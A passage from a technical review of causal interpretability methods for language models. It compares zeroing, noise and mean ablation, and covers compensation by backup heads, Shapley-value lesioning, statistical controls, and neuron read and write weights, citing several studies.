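Noise gave the closest match and varied least. However, "ablation" and "zero" both set the selected weights to zero, and Yang, Guan and colleagues call the distinction between them primarily computational. The two should therefore do the same damage, but their rates of complete matches differ by 20 percentage points, twice the gap between noise and "ablation". Something other than the choice between noise and zeroing must have affected the results, perhaps the software or the small and unequal numbers of selections. The match rates are also inconsistent across their tables. Another table gives 99.9% for noise, 84.6% for "ablation" and 91.1% for "zero".

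Noise also had more chances to produce a good match. The study tried every combination of layer, proportion of units and noise strength, then chose the best match for each patient. Zeroing has no strength to vary, so the same grid contains far fewer distinct kinds of damage.

The noise was also strong, although its advocates describe it as gradual degradation. In the main study, it multiplied each affected weight w by 1 + ε, where ε has a standard deviation σ of between 1.1 and 2.0. The mean squared change is σ²w², which is 1.2 to 4 times the w² from zeroing, so by this measure the noise disturbs the weights more than removing them would. It also changes the sign of between 18% and 31% of the affected weights. The advantage of noise may come from producing a wider variety of errors.

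The low variation is useful when simulating a patient, because the result doesn't depend on a lucky selection of units. But a result that hardly depends on which units were damaged is less useful for locating a function. Yang, Guan and colleagues suggest that zeroing produces high variation because some sets of units are critical and others redundant. Researchers usually use masking to find such sets.

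For the main study, they used only noise and extended the comparison to 278 patients. With the best of 4,000 settings and 50 selections of units, they matched 97.8% of the patients in at least six categories. When they kept each patient's best setting but took the median over the 50 selections, the figure was 55.8%. Much of the close fit to individual patients therefore came from picking the best of the 50 selections.

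### Other kinds of damage, and other standards

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to damage a component. One sets its output to zero. The other replaces its weights with random values from the distribution used to initialise a network before training. This erases what the component has learned but leaves it active, so it sends a meaningless signal instead of none.

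They studied OLMo, an ordinary language model, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer sends each token to 8 of its 64 MLP blocks, called experts. To select targets, they trained each model further on speech from patients with one of two kinds of aphasia. Broca's aphasia makes speech halting and ungrammatical, while Wernicke's leaves it fluent but short of meaning. They then ranked components by how strongly this training acted on their weights. Damaging the top 2% of components lowered the models' scores on a text version of a clinical test more than damaging the same number of randomly chosen components. When asked "How are you today?", OLMoE replied "YES, I am doing well today" after damage to randomly chosen components and only "Yes" after damage to those linked to Broca's aphasia.

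Wang and colleagues plot clinical scores for overwriting weights but not for zeroing them, so it is unclear whether zeroing would have ranked the targets the same way. The test diagnoses aphasia below 93.8, and the undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so even slight damage could lead to a diagnosis. The comparison with random damage is therefore more informative than the diagnosis.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, compared damaged language models with people who have aphasia. They zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix at a time, in five models with about 1 billion parameters each. They used a larger language model to check the outputs for 21 symptoms, and scored 6,000 human responses, including 1,000 from people without aphasia, in the same way. The damaged models showed the full range of symptoms,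 but in proportions largely unlike those of patients.

To check their choice of replacement, Roll and colleagues set weights to the matrix's mean instead of zero and obtained qualitatively similar results. This is a weak check because the weights in such matrices usually average close to zero, which makes the two replacements almost the same. Replacing the component's output with its average over ordinary text would have been a stricter test, since that average can be far from zero.

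### What a match to patients can establish

A match to patients shows that damage can make a model produce errors in similar proportions to theirs. Which method better measures a component's causal role depends on what the component contributes in the undamaged model, and clinical data don't measure that. If strokes tend to weaken and scramble brain tissue instead of cleanly removing it, noise could resemble a stroke more closely than masking does and still be worse at identifying what an attention head does.

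Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* that a model can match a patient's error rates exactly while failing on different pictures, so they tested whether the same pictures were difficult for LLaVA and 88 patients. The rank correlation across pictures was between 0.32 and 0.50 for six of eight response categories. It was 0.110 for real words that resemble the target only in sound and 0.084 for invented words unlike the target, and neither was statistically significant.

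Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues had predicted weak correlations for both categories, because LLaVA has no stage that assembles words from sounds. A successful prediction like this is better evidence than a match chosen from thousands of settings. But some pictures may be hard for both patients and models because their names are rare or the drawings are ambiguous, in which case many kinds of damage would produce similar correlations. The study used only noise, so it can't show whether noise reproduces the pattern better than zeroing does.

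A fairer comparison of the methods would use a network whose workings are already known, or test which method better predicts the result of a new intervention. Guo, Du and Chen did a small test of the second kind when they kept two blocks and zeroed the rest.

### Influence on later components and importance for the answer

A component can strongly affect later components but have little effect on the answer. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) measured these effects separately in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*. Their prompts state which of three connections exist between points A, B and C. Given the same connections, one task asks whether there is a path from A to C through B, and another asks whether A connects directly to C.

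In each model, they studied three attention heads and the residual stream at one later layer. To measure influence, they shifted a head's output in both directions along the line that best separates the two tasks. The shift δ was two standard deviations of the head's normal variation along that line. With z₊ and z₋ for the resulting values at a later site,

influence = (z₊ − z₋)/2δ

These shifts are deliberate, but they measure the same kind of sensitivity as noise does and preserve the sign of that sensitivity. Subtracting the responses to opposite shifts also cancels the curvature term, which is the same in both directions. Mohapatra and Bassett measured importance by replacing a site's whole output with its mean and recording the fall in the logit margin.

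A head's influence depended on whether it was measured for the path or for the direct connection. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, an open model, the first head's influence on the third was 0.0107 for the path and 0.0238 for the direct connection. Its influence on the later residual stream was 0.0446 for the path and 0.0346 for the direct connection.

Mohapatra and Bassett then treated the six influence values and the four importance values as two vectors, and measured how far each vector turned when the task changed. The influence vector turned further in all four models they compared, by 30° in Gemma-2-9B, 12° in Qwen3-14B, 14° in Llama 3.1 8B and less than 1° in Falcon-H1-7B.

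This comparison strongly favours influence, because replacing the residual stream does far more damage than replacing one head. The stream therefore accounted for between 97.8% and 99.95% of the squared length of the importance vectors. If its share is 97.8% and all three heads reverse their effects completely, the cosine of the angle is 0.978 − 0.022 = 0.956, so the importance vector turns by only 17°. With a share of 99.95%, it turns by less than 3°. When Mohapatra and Bassett left out the residual stream, importance turned further than influence in Gemma and Falcon, but less far in Qwen and Llama. Their data therefore show that influence changes with the task, but not that it generally changes more than importance.

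A second experiment shows more clearly that a head can respond strongly to a fact even when the answer hardly depends on that head alone. Mohapatra and Bassett altered an early part of the stream so that the model answered a question about fact 2 when the prompt asked about fact 1. In Gemma, this raised the share of the third head's response due to fact 2 by 97 percentage points, but restoring only that head's original output reversed just 1.6% of the change in the logit margin.

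Sensitivity also depends on the other facts in the prompt. The researchers asked versions of Gemma and Qwen, trained further on such tasks, whether two connections both existed. They made an identical change to the second head's output in two settings. When the fact behind the change could decide the answer, the third head's mean squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, as when it could not. A sensitivity measured on one set of prompts may therefore not hold on another, even for the same head and the same change.

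### Ranking neurons with noise and testing them by masking

Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, also used both methods, first noise to choose neurons and then zeroing to test them. They added strong Gaussian noise to the embeddings of a 30-token text 100 times and ranked the neurons by the average absolute change in their activations. They then zeroed the top neuron, the top two, the top three and so on, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a higher value means worse predictions.

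In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, zeroing between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to severely impair the model. Zeroing three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 22,000 in Qwen2.5-72B and from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹ in Gemma-7B. In Qwen2.5-32B, zeroing 45 neurons raised it only from 7 to 101. Three of the largest models scored zero on all seven benchmarks afterwards, so these neurons appear to support text production in general rather than any particular skill.

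Qin and colleagues added noise to the input rather than to each neuron's own output. This measures how strongly a neuron responds but not whether later parts of the network use the response, so their causal evidence comes entirely from zeroing neurons. Their ranking also favours neurons with large activations, because they didn't scale the changes in activation.

The noise ranking was nevertheless a useful guide. In three models with at least 70 billion parameters, Qin and colleagues also ranked neurons by activation size and by gradient size. Zeroing up to 1,000 neurons from either ranking raised perplexity only modestly. The poor result for gradients is understandable, since a gradient describes the effect of a small change to one neuron and can miss a collapse that occurs only when several neurons are zeroed completely.

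Qin and colleagues report that zeroing any one of the critical neurons had little effect, but zeroing all of them together made the model fail suddenly. A ranking based on zeroing neurons one at a time could therefore have missed them. However, their procedure finds the shortest run of neurons from the top of the noise ranking that causes a collapse, which may not be the smallest set that would cause one. A neuron near the top might be harmless to remove and still count as critical because neurons ranked below it are needed to cause the collapse.

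### Where the methods agree

Masking and random perturbation agree most clearly about large differences, such as the one between early and late layers. Morcos and colleagues found that zeroing units did more harm in early layers than in late ones in all three of their image classifiers. Yang, Guan and colleagues found the same pattern when they used noise to damage layers of LLaVA. Its average accuracy was 20.2% with the first layer damaged and 71.9% with the last layer damaged. Damage to an early layer passes through more of the network, so both methods should detect this difference.

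The two methods agree less reliably on the kind of error that damage causes. In LLaVA, semantic errors came mainly from adding noise to the middle and upper layers. Roll and colleagues, who used zeroing, found that damage to early layers disproportionately caused semantic symptoms. The studies also used different models, tasks and definitions of a semantic error, so the method of damage may not explain the difference.

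Guo, Du and Chen provide the most direct comparison for single components. Their two rankings differ most notably on a layer whose output depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. None of these studies ranks the same individual components of a language model by both noise and zeroing, so the evidence that random perturbation and masking rank components differently in trained language models comes mainly from donor swaps.

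## Compensation by other components and the controls a result needs

A component can contribute a lot to an answer and still have almost no measured effect when masked. On the sentences about Mary and John, three name mover heads in GPT-2 small write the correct name into the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) zeroed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Meanwhile, eight other heads that earlier researchers had identified as backups increased their combined direct contribution to the margin from 0.57 to 1.68.

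Other components change in ways that partly make up for the missing one, which is called compensation or self-repair. As a result, someone who looked only at the margin would conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this compensation after the mythical monster that grew new heads in place of severed ones. They studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they measured its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer, then the total effect of replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

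The total effect of masking a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect for most prompts and layers. This was unexpected, because masking a layer removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues compared every later layer's direct effect before and after the masking. In one example, when they masked attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than it had in the intact model. Many late MLP layers, which lower the top answer's logit in the intact model, lowered it less once the attention layer that had been raising it was masked.

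When McGrath and colleagues masked middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that directly adds 1 to the logit would therefore show a total effect of only about 0.3. Later attention layers did more of the compensating when the masked layer was early, and MLP layers did nearly all of it when masking reached layer 23.

Only the attention layers' response suggests that the network has a backup component. Suppose a head adds 3 to the output and a later MLP layer cancels half of whatever the head writes. Masking the head then lowers the output by 1.5 instead of 3, even though no other component can replace the head's contribution. A total effect smaller than the direct effect therefore does not by itself show redundancy.

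The researchers who first described backup heads in GPT-2 small suspected that dropout caused them, since it trains a network to cope with missing activations. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour networks that can do without it.

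Normalisation also compensates for a removed component, even when no other component changes what it writes. Suppose the stream has 6 units along the direction of the answer, 3 of them from the component under study, and 8 units at right angles to it. The stream's length is 10, so dividing by the length gives a value of 0.6 along the answer direction. Removing the component leaves 3 units along the answer direction and 8 at right angles, which reduces the length to 8.54 and gives a normalised value of 0.35. Dividing by the original length would have given 0.30, so the rescaling restores about a sixth of the loss.

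### When either component is enough

Compensation can be complete. Let a and b be two components that both equal 1 on the test inputs, with

Y = a + b − ab

Either one alone is enough to make Y equal 1.

| Masked | a | b | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masking either component alone suggests that it doesn't matter, but masking both removes the whole output. The slope of Y with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero, so attribution patching also misses both.

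Noise on a alone has no effect, however strong, because Y stays at 1 as long as b does. Noise on both changes Y by −ε₁ε₂, minus the product of the two random numbers. If each has a standard deviation of 0.1, the root-mean-square change in Y is only 0.01, whereas zeroing both changes Y by 1. Perturbing everything at once with weak noise is therefore a poor way to look for backups.

The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, here 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. GPT-2 small has a similar interaction. When Gong and colleagues masked the name movers and the backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

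A component c that also equals 1 but doesn't appear in the formula has the same activation, slope and effect when masked as b. Gong and colleagues use an equivalent formula to prove that no score based on these three measurements in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The experimenter can tell b from c only after masking a.

### Finding the backups

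Conditional co-ablation does this systematically. The experimenter names a primary set, such as the three name movers, and masks every other head twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary set already masked. A head's score is the growth in its effect:

score = D(head, primary set masked) − D(head, intact model)

The size of an effect, D, is the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. With vᵢ for the change in the logit of token i, pᵢ for the token's original probability and v̄ for the weighted average change,

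D = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

This ignores equal shifts in all the logits, which don't change the probabilities. In the example, b's score is positive and c's is zero. With 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, the method takes 283 passes over the prompts after the first intact one, two for each candidate and one for the masked primary set.

Gong and colleagues measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 if the ranking were random. They repeated the comparison with four replacement values.

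| Replacement | Effect in the intact model | Growth in effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Resampled | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Gaussian | 0.699 | 0.963 |

The growth score did better than masking in the intact model with every replacement, and the choice of replacement affected it much less. But for the two random replacements, Gong and colleagues drew one value for each head and kept it for all the measurements, so each head in effect received an arbitrary constant. The table doesn't show how the method would perform with a new donor for every prompt.

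Most of the improvement comes from subtracting each head's effect before the name movers were removed. Ranking heads only by their effect afterwards gave 0.758 with zeroing, because heads that had mattered all along also ranked highly. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisors at their original values, the growth score rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling can account for only about a fifth of it.

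A further control tested whether any equally damaging intervention would have exposed the same backup heads. It used the 16 sets, out of 5,000 random sets of three heads, that were closest to the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the score averaged 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

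To test whether a head's response repairs the output, Gong and colleagues masked the primary set of name movers and froze the suspected backup heads at their original outputs. Masking alone lowered the margin by 0.28. Freezing the eight known backups lowered it by a further 0.57, for a total drop of about 0.85 without their response.

These results are weaker evidence that the score can find unknown backups. Only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were known backups. The earlier researchers had also identified those backups by how their direct effects changed when the name movers were missing, which favored a score based on growth. In a test that didn't need these labels, Gong and colleagues compared the score with the repair measured by freezing, for 12 combinations of primary set and prompts. The rank correlation was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12. The score is useful for shortlisting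 candidates, which the experimenter can then test by freezing.

### Averaging over many damaged networks

Conditional co-ablation requires someone to know the primary set already. Shapley-value lesioning does not. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Imagine adding a network's components one at a time in random order, starting from a network with all of them masked. A component's Shapley value is the average improvement when its turn comes:

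value of i = average over orderings of [V(earlier components and i) − V(earlier components)]

where V is the network's performance with only the listed components active.

In the two-component example, whichever of a and b comes first raises Y from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first half the time, so each has a value of ½. The irrelevant component c has a value of 0. The values always add up to the difference in Y between the intact network and the fully masked one, so redundancy doesn't reduce the total credit as it does when each component is masked alone.

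Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied this method to the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight experts in each of 32 layers. There are 256 factorial orderings, too many to try, so they sampled 1,000. That still requires up to 256,000 differently damaged networks, compared with 256 for masking each expert once. The computation took just under nine days on one A100 processor, even with the model's weights compressed to 4 bits and only a few dozen questions per task.

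One expert in the first layer stood out on arithmetic, language identification and capital cities. The intact model's average accuracy was 87.8%, and removing this expert lowered it by 16%. Removing the seven other experts in that layer made no significant difference.

Dixit and colleagues then tested the values on school mathematics problems, which the intact model answered correctly about 65% of the time. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values for arithmetic reduced accuracy by 14%, and removing a single high-value expert reduced it by about as much. Accuracy fell to zero when they removed the 40 experts with the highest values. Removing 40 experts at random would also have been a useful control, because some of that drop may come from losing any 40 experts.

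How much a few components matter also depends on how the network was trained. Dixit and colleagues masked the 40 most valuable of 200 neurons in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Accuracy fell only to 50% in networks trained without a penalty on large weights, but it fell to chance in networks trained with one, because the penalty had made them rely on fewer neurons.

Shapley values have two drawbacks besides the computation they require. In a random ordering, an expert is equally likely to have any position, so about half the measurements come from networks that lack more than half of the other experts. These networks may behave unlike anything training produced, and an expert's contribution to them may be a poor guide to its role in the intact model. A Shapley value is also an average, so it doesn't show when a component matters. A value of ½ could belong to one of two interchangeable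 components or to a component that always adds ½, whichever others are present. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual values can't distinguish these cases and that doing so requires measuring pairs.

### Opposing neurons in the same group

Masking several components together can reveal that one backs up another, but it can also hide components whose effects cancel out, like the parts described earlier that add 5 and subtract 5.

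Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, measures this kind of cancellation with the ratio

R = (Σt)² / Σt²

where each t is one contribution. R is below 1 if the contributions mostly cancel and above 1 if they mostly reinforce each other. For three neurons that contribute +5, −4 and +2, it is 9/45 = 0.2. If an experimenter treats the first two as a single unit that contributes +1, it becomes 9/5 = 1.8, and strong cancellation looks like reinforcement.

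Shu found this problem in the last MLP layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The experiment slightly changed an internal signal for whether two named people shared an attribute, then traced how the change reached the answer. When the layer's neurons were treated as one unit, R was lower for this change than for random changes of the same size, by 0.03 in Qwen and 0.05 in Llama. Treating a selected eighth of the neurons separately widened these gaps to 0.11 and 0.17, although the total effect was the same by construction. Masking the whole layer would measure roughly the net sum, so it would miss the opposing effects within the layer.

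On new inputs, weakening the selected neurons' response by 10% increased the effect of the change, as expected if they had been opposing it. The increases were tiny, about 0.00014 logits in Qwen and 0.00006 in Llama. In Qwen, random groups of neurons with closely matched response strength produced most of that increase, so the evidence that the selected neurons are special is better for Llama.

In a single run on an image classifier, weakening one group of neurons increased the background's influence on the choice between two bird species and reduced its influence on the choice between two other species. So whether the neurons oppose a signal depends on which output the experimenter measures.

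Cancellation can be much larger than in Shu's experiments. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, asked language models that accept audio whether a person describing a picture was cognitively healthy or impaired. In Kimi-Audio, zeroing a chosen 0.5% of the MLP neurons raised the average probability of "impaired" by 0.267. Zeroing 1%, including all of the original neurons, raised it by only 0.064, so the added neurons must have offset most of the effect.

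### What to compare a result with

Zeroing thousands of neurons will usually change something, so an effect means little until it is compared with the effect of zeroing other neurons. Zhao and colleagues' experiment is a good example because they planned these comparisons in detail.

For each model and type of input, the researchers took 15 healthy and 15 impaired recordings that the model classified correctly and confidently. From these they built a "healthy" set and an "impaired" set of neurons, each containing the 0.5% of all MLP neurons that were most clearly active more often for that answer than for the other. They tested the sets on different speakers. Five of the eight models did the task well enough to be included, which gave 24 sets.

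Each selected set was compared with 20 random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer and were also zeroed. Matching the layers matters because damage to early layers usually does more harm than damage to later ones. Seven of the 24 selected sets had significantly larger effects than their random counterparts. The four strongest shifted the log-odds of "impaired" by 1.6 to 2.6, compared with averages of at most 0.17 for the random sets. Zeroing Kimi-Audio's strongest "healthy" set changed 88% of the model's correct "healthy" answers to "impaired", compared with 16% for random sets.

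Comparison with a random set of components can also show that the reason for choosing certain components was bad. In a model trained on gene activity in single cells, heads picked for their attention scores mattered less than heads picked at random.

Matching control sets by size and layer may still not be enough, because zeroing a very active neuron removes more than zeroing a quiet one. A method that picks active neurons will find large effects whatever the neurons represent. For the eight strongest sets, Zhao and colleagues drew 20 more control sets from neurons with similar activity in the same layers. Six of the eight passed, including the top four, but by a smaller margin than against the earlier controls. For one "impaired" set in Qwen3-Omni, zeroing the matched neurons had about twice the effect of zeroing the selected ones, in the opposite direction.

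If the claim is about a direction instead of a set of neurons, the natural control is a random direction of equal length, drawn to match real activations where possible. Zhao and colleagues pushed the selected neurons' activations towards their average values for one answer. The model's answers changed steadily as the push grew, but not significantly more than with random pushes of the same length. Zhao and colleagues therefore base their causal claim on zeroing alone.

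They also checked how zeroing the neurons changed the models' outputs. For the four strongest sets, adding the same constant to every recording's log-odds would account for 61–91% of the squared change, and the models still ranked the recordings in much the same order. The neurons mostly affect how readily a model answers "impaired", and have less effect on how well it distinguishes the two groups. Accuracy alone would not have separated these two effects. When Zhao and colleagues asked the models for the speaker's gender instead, zeroing the same neurons left the answers unchanged.

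### Seeds, intervals and dead salmon

To test a selected set, Zhao and colleagues compare its effect x with the mean m and standard deviation s of the effects of K control sets:

t = (x − m) / (s√(1 + 1/K))

For example, one "impaired" set in MiniCPM-o shifted the log-odds by −2.63, while its 20 activity-matched sets shifted them by −0.64 on average (standard deviation 0.86). This gives t = −2.26 and p ≈ 0.035.

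The number of control sets matters here, not the number of recordings. A more familiar test compares the selected set with its controls recording by recording. When Zhao and colleagues applied that test to random sets alone, 75–95% of them came out as significantly different from the others. A network gives the same output every time it runs on the same input, so any two sets of neurons have consistently different effects, and with enough recordings almost any difference becomes significant.

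Repeating an experiment with new random seeds shows only how much the result varies with whatever the seed controls. Gong and colleagues repeated theirs with four samples of prompts, and the score of 0.941 varied by only 0.004. The 95% confidence interval was much wider, from 0.885 to 0.986, probably because there are only eight backups to find. Neither figure shows how much the score would change with a different model or a newly trained copy of the same one.

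The sample used to select components can matter just as much. For one MiniCPM-o set, using 5 or 10 recordings per answer instead of 15 to choose the neurons reversed the direction of the effect. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their results hold for sets of neurons but are weaker evidence about which individual neurons belong in them.

Results also need to be corrected for the number of tests. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent brain activity. They had tested thousands of points in the image, and some passed the significance threshold by chance. The activity vanished when they corrected for the number of tests. MiniCPM-o has 442,368 MLP neurons, so testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about 22,000 false positives even if no neuron had an effect.

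Critics of interpretability research call a convincing explanation a "dead salmon" if the method would also produce it where there is nothing to explain. To test for this, the experimenter runs the whole procedure, including the selection of components, on a randomly initialised network, which has the same architecture as the trained one but has learned nothing. If the procedure also finds a "refusal neuron" there, with a similar effect relative to its controls, the original finding may come from the architecture or the selection method.

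Accuracy is a poor measure when the control is to mask components in an untrained network. Such a network already answers at chance, so its accuracy can't fall further and the control would pass automatically. It is more informative to measure the change in the whole output distribution and compare it with the changes caused by masking random sets of components. A related control keeps the trained network but shuffles the labels before selecting components. Zhao and colleagues found that the true labels separated the neurons' activity better than any shuffled version, though some of the same neurons appeared in both selections.

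### The order of work for one measurement

1. State the question as a claim that could be false. Name the component, the behaviour and whether the claim is that the model needs the component, that the component carries certain information or that the output is sensitive to it.
2. Choose the output measure and the inputs. Keep the inputs for selecting components separate from those for testing them, and add an unrelated task to detect general damage.
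3. Choose the intervention that fits the claim, with its replacement value or noise size, and decide in advance which result would count against the claim.
4. Test the code by replacing the component's output with its own unchanged value. The model's output should stay exactly the same.
5. Run the intervention and record the effect on every input, since positive and negative effects can average to zero. Measure the direct effect as well as the total.
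6. If the total effect is small, look for compensation. Compare later components' direct effects before and after, mask likely backups jointly with the component, and freeze them to see whether their response was repairing the output.
7. If the component is a group, divide it and test the parts, in case they cancel.
8. Repeat the intervention on at least 20 control sets with the same size and layers, and on others with similar activity. For a direction, use random directions of equal length.
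9. Repeat the whole procedure with new seeds and new selection samples, and on a randomly initialised network. Correct for the number of components tested.
10. Report the effect in its original units beside the spread of the control effects, with a confidence interval, the replacement value or noise size, and the number of components tested, including those that showed nothing. Limit the conclusion to the claim in step 1 and to the inputs tested.

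## Concepts in the weights a component reads with and writes with

A neuron can respond to one concept and write another. In Llama 3.1 8B, neuron 2760 in layer 28 adds "John" to the residual stream for two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) notes that an automatic description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John. The description covers only what the neuron reads, and "John" is in what it writes. Whether an intervention can detect either concept depends on where the experimenter applies it and on whether the neuron is active at the time.

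### A neuron with a threshold

Take an invented neuron that reads dimension 1 of the stream and writes to dimension 2. Its activation is

n = max(0, x₁ − 0.5)

and it adds 2n to dimension 2. Let dimension 1 stand for "this text is about France" and dimension 2 for "Paris". On prompt A, which is about France, x₁ is 1.5, so the neuron fires at 1 and adds 2 units of Paris. On prompt B, x₁ is 0 and the neuron is silent. The table gives the size of the change in dimension 2, as a root mean square for the two random interventions.

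| Intervention | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing the neuron | 2 | 0 |
| Unit noise on its activation | 2 | 2 |
| Zeroing dimension 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Unit noise on dimension 1 | 1.74 | 0.92 |

Unit noise on dimension 1 lifts x₁ above the threshold in about 31% of draws on B, and the neuron then fires. On A it pushes x₁ below the threshold in about 16% of draws and silences the neuron.

Zeroing dimension 1 has the same effect on this neuron as zeroing the neuron itself, but on prompt A it also removes the information about France from the input of every other component that reads dimension 1. Any change in the model's answer may therefore come from those other components. Adding noise to dimension 1 causes the same problem on both prompts.

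An experimenter who zeroed the neuron only on prompts like B would find no sign that it writes Paris. Adding noise to the activation reveals the connection on either prompt because the noise bypasses the threshold. For the same reason, the noise can't show that the model would use the connection. Suppose the threshold were 50 instead of 0.5 and no text ever brought the neuron to it. The same noise would still move dimension 2 by 2 units, although the neuron would never write anything.

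Half the noise draws on B also make the activation negative, which subtracts Paris. This never happens in the intact network, where the neuron's activation can't be negative. Replacing the neuron's activation on B with its activation on A avoids this problem, since it adds exactly the 2 units that the neuron writes when it fires. But it doesn't show whether anything in B could switch the neuron on.

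All this is reasoning about an invented neuron, not evidence from a trained model.

Interventions on the weights follow the same arithmetic. Noise on the write weights has no effect on B because the neuron is silent there, but noise on all the read weights can make it fire, because the noisy weights respond to whatever else is in the stream. If the rest of the stream has length 1, unit noise on each read weight makes the neuron fire in 31% of draws. With length 10, it fires in 48%, so the firing rate reflects the size of the stream more than it reflects France.

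Zeroing the read weights silences this neuron only because its threshold is positive. A neuron with a resting activation of 0.5 would stay at 0.5 on every prompt, and its write weights would keep adding the same amount to the stream.

### How much of a real model is silent

On most tokens, most neurons in large models are closer to prompt B than to prompt A. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. The study also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

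The share depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed grew about twentyfold. Weak activations are also not always zero. Still, zeroing a neuron on a random token will usually reveal little about what it can write.

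An experimenter therefore needs prompts on which the neuron fires, and the weights can help find them. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates the output of some first-layer attention heads in GPT-2 small as a weighted summary of the surrounding text, which neurons read. Given this approximation and one sample of text, the weights show which properties of a text a neuron responds to. For example, one neuron distinguishes Commonwealth English from American English. The method can identify such neurons even if they never fired on the sample.

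The weights are a less reliable guide to what a neuron writes. *Through the Looking Glass* reports that a unit's contribution to predictions depends about equally on its write weights and on when it fires. In the paper's main model, the write weights alone narrowed that contribution only to about a seventh of the vocabulary. The read weights did better for a unit's strongest triggers, correctly identifying 58.9% of the top eight, 37 times the rate expected by chance. They did worse than chance for lower-ranked triggers.

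The choice of coordinates can also hide a connection between two units. *Through the Looking Glass* used the unembedding to describe what one unit wrote, and typical states of a later unit's layer to describe what that later unit read. The two descriptions had a correlation of −0.02. Using the later unit's layer to describe both raised the correlation to 0.28. A write vector that seems irrelevant to a concept when described with the unembedding may therefore look relevant when described using an earlier layer.

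### Removing one concept from either side

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, masked parts of a neuron's read weights and parts of its write weights separately. To remove the part of a weight vector w that lies along a direction v of length 1, they compute

w′ = w − (w·v)v

Removing v from the read weights r changes what the neuron reads from an input x by (r·v)(v·x), which is zero when x has no component along v. Removing v from the write weights w changes the neuron's output by n(w·v)v, which depends on the input only through the activation n. A neuron can therefore respond to different concepts on different inputs, but whenever it fires, it writes all the concepts in its write weights at once.

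Avrahamy and colleagues find the directions by first multiplying a weight vector by the unembedding, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. They then search near that vector for directions with extreme scores on a few tokens and ordinary scores on the rest. After finding one, they hide its tokens and search again, 50 times in all. The search needs no input text. They tested the directions on 100 random neurons in each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Llama 3.1 8B.

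For the read side, they edited the gate's weights, which largely determine whether a gated neuron fires. For each neuron, they took the 1,000 inputs that activated it most and assigned each input to the direction that matched it best. Removing a direction drove the neuron's activation towards zero on the inputs assigned to that direction and left it nearly unchanged on the others.

The way they grouped inputs partly guarantees this contrast. The edit changes what the gate reads by (r·v)(v·x), and they grouped inputs by the size of v·x, so the edit should affect the matching inputs more. The activation's fall nearly to zero is more informative, because the grouping didn't guarantee it.

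For the write side, they had the model put the write vector into words. The prompt listed a few words, each followed by itself (such as "cat → cat"), with the vector in place of the next word. Removing one direction from the vector made that direction's tokens appear 87–90% less often in the model's output. Removing a different direction made those tokens appear 14–24% more often on average, but the effect varied widely between neurons (standard deviation 55–60 points).

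This write-side test can find the concept a neuron writes even when the neuron doesn't fire. Like adding noise to an activation, it can't show that the model uses the concept. Neither test measured whether editing a neuron changed the model's answer to an ordinary question.

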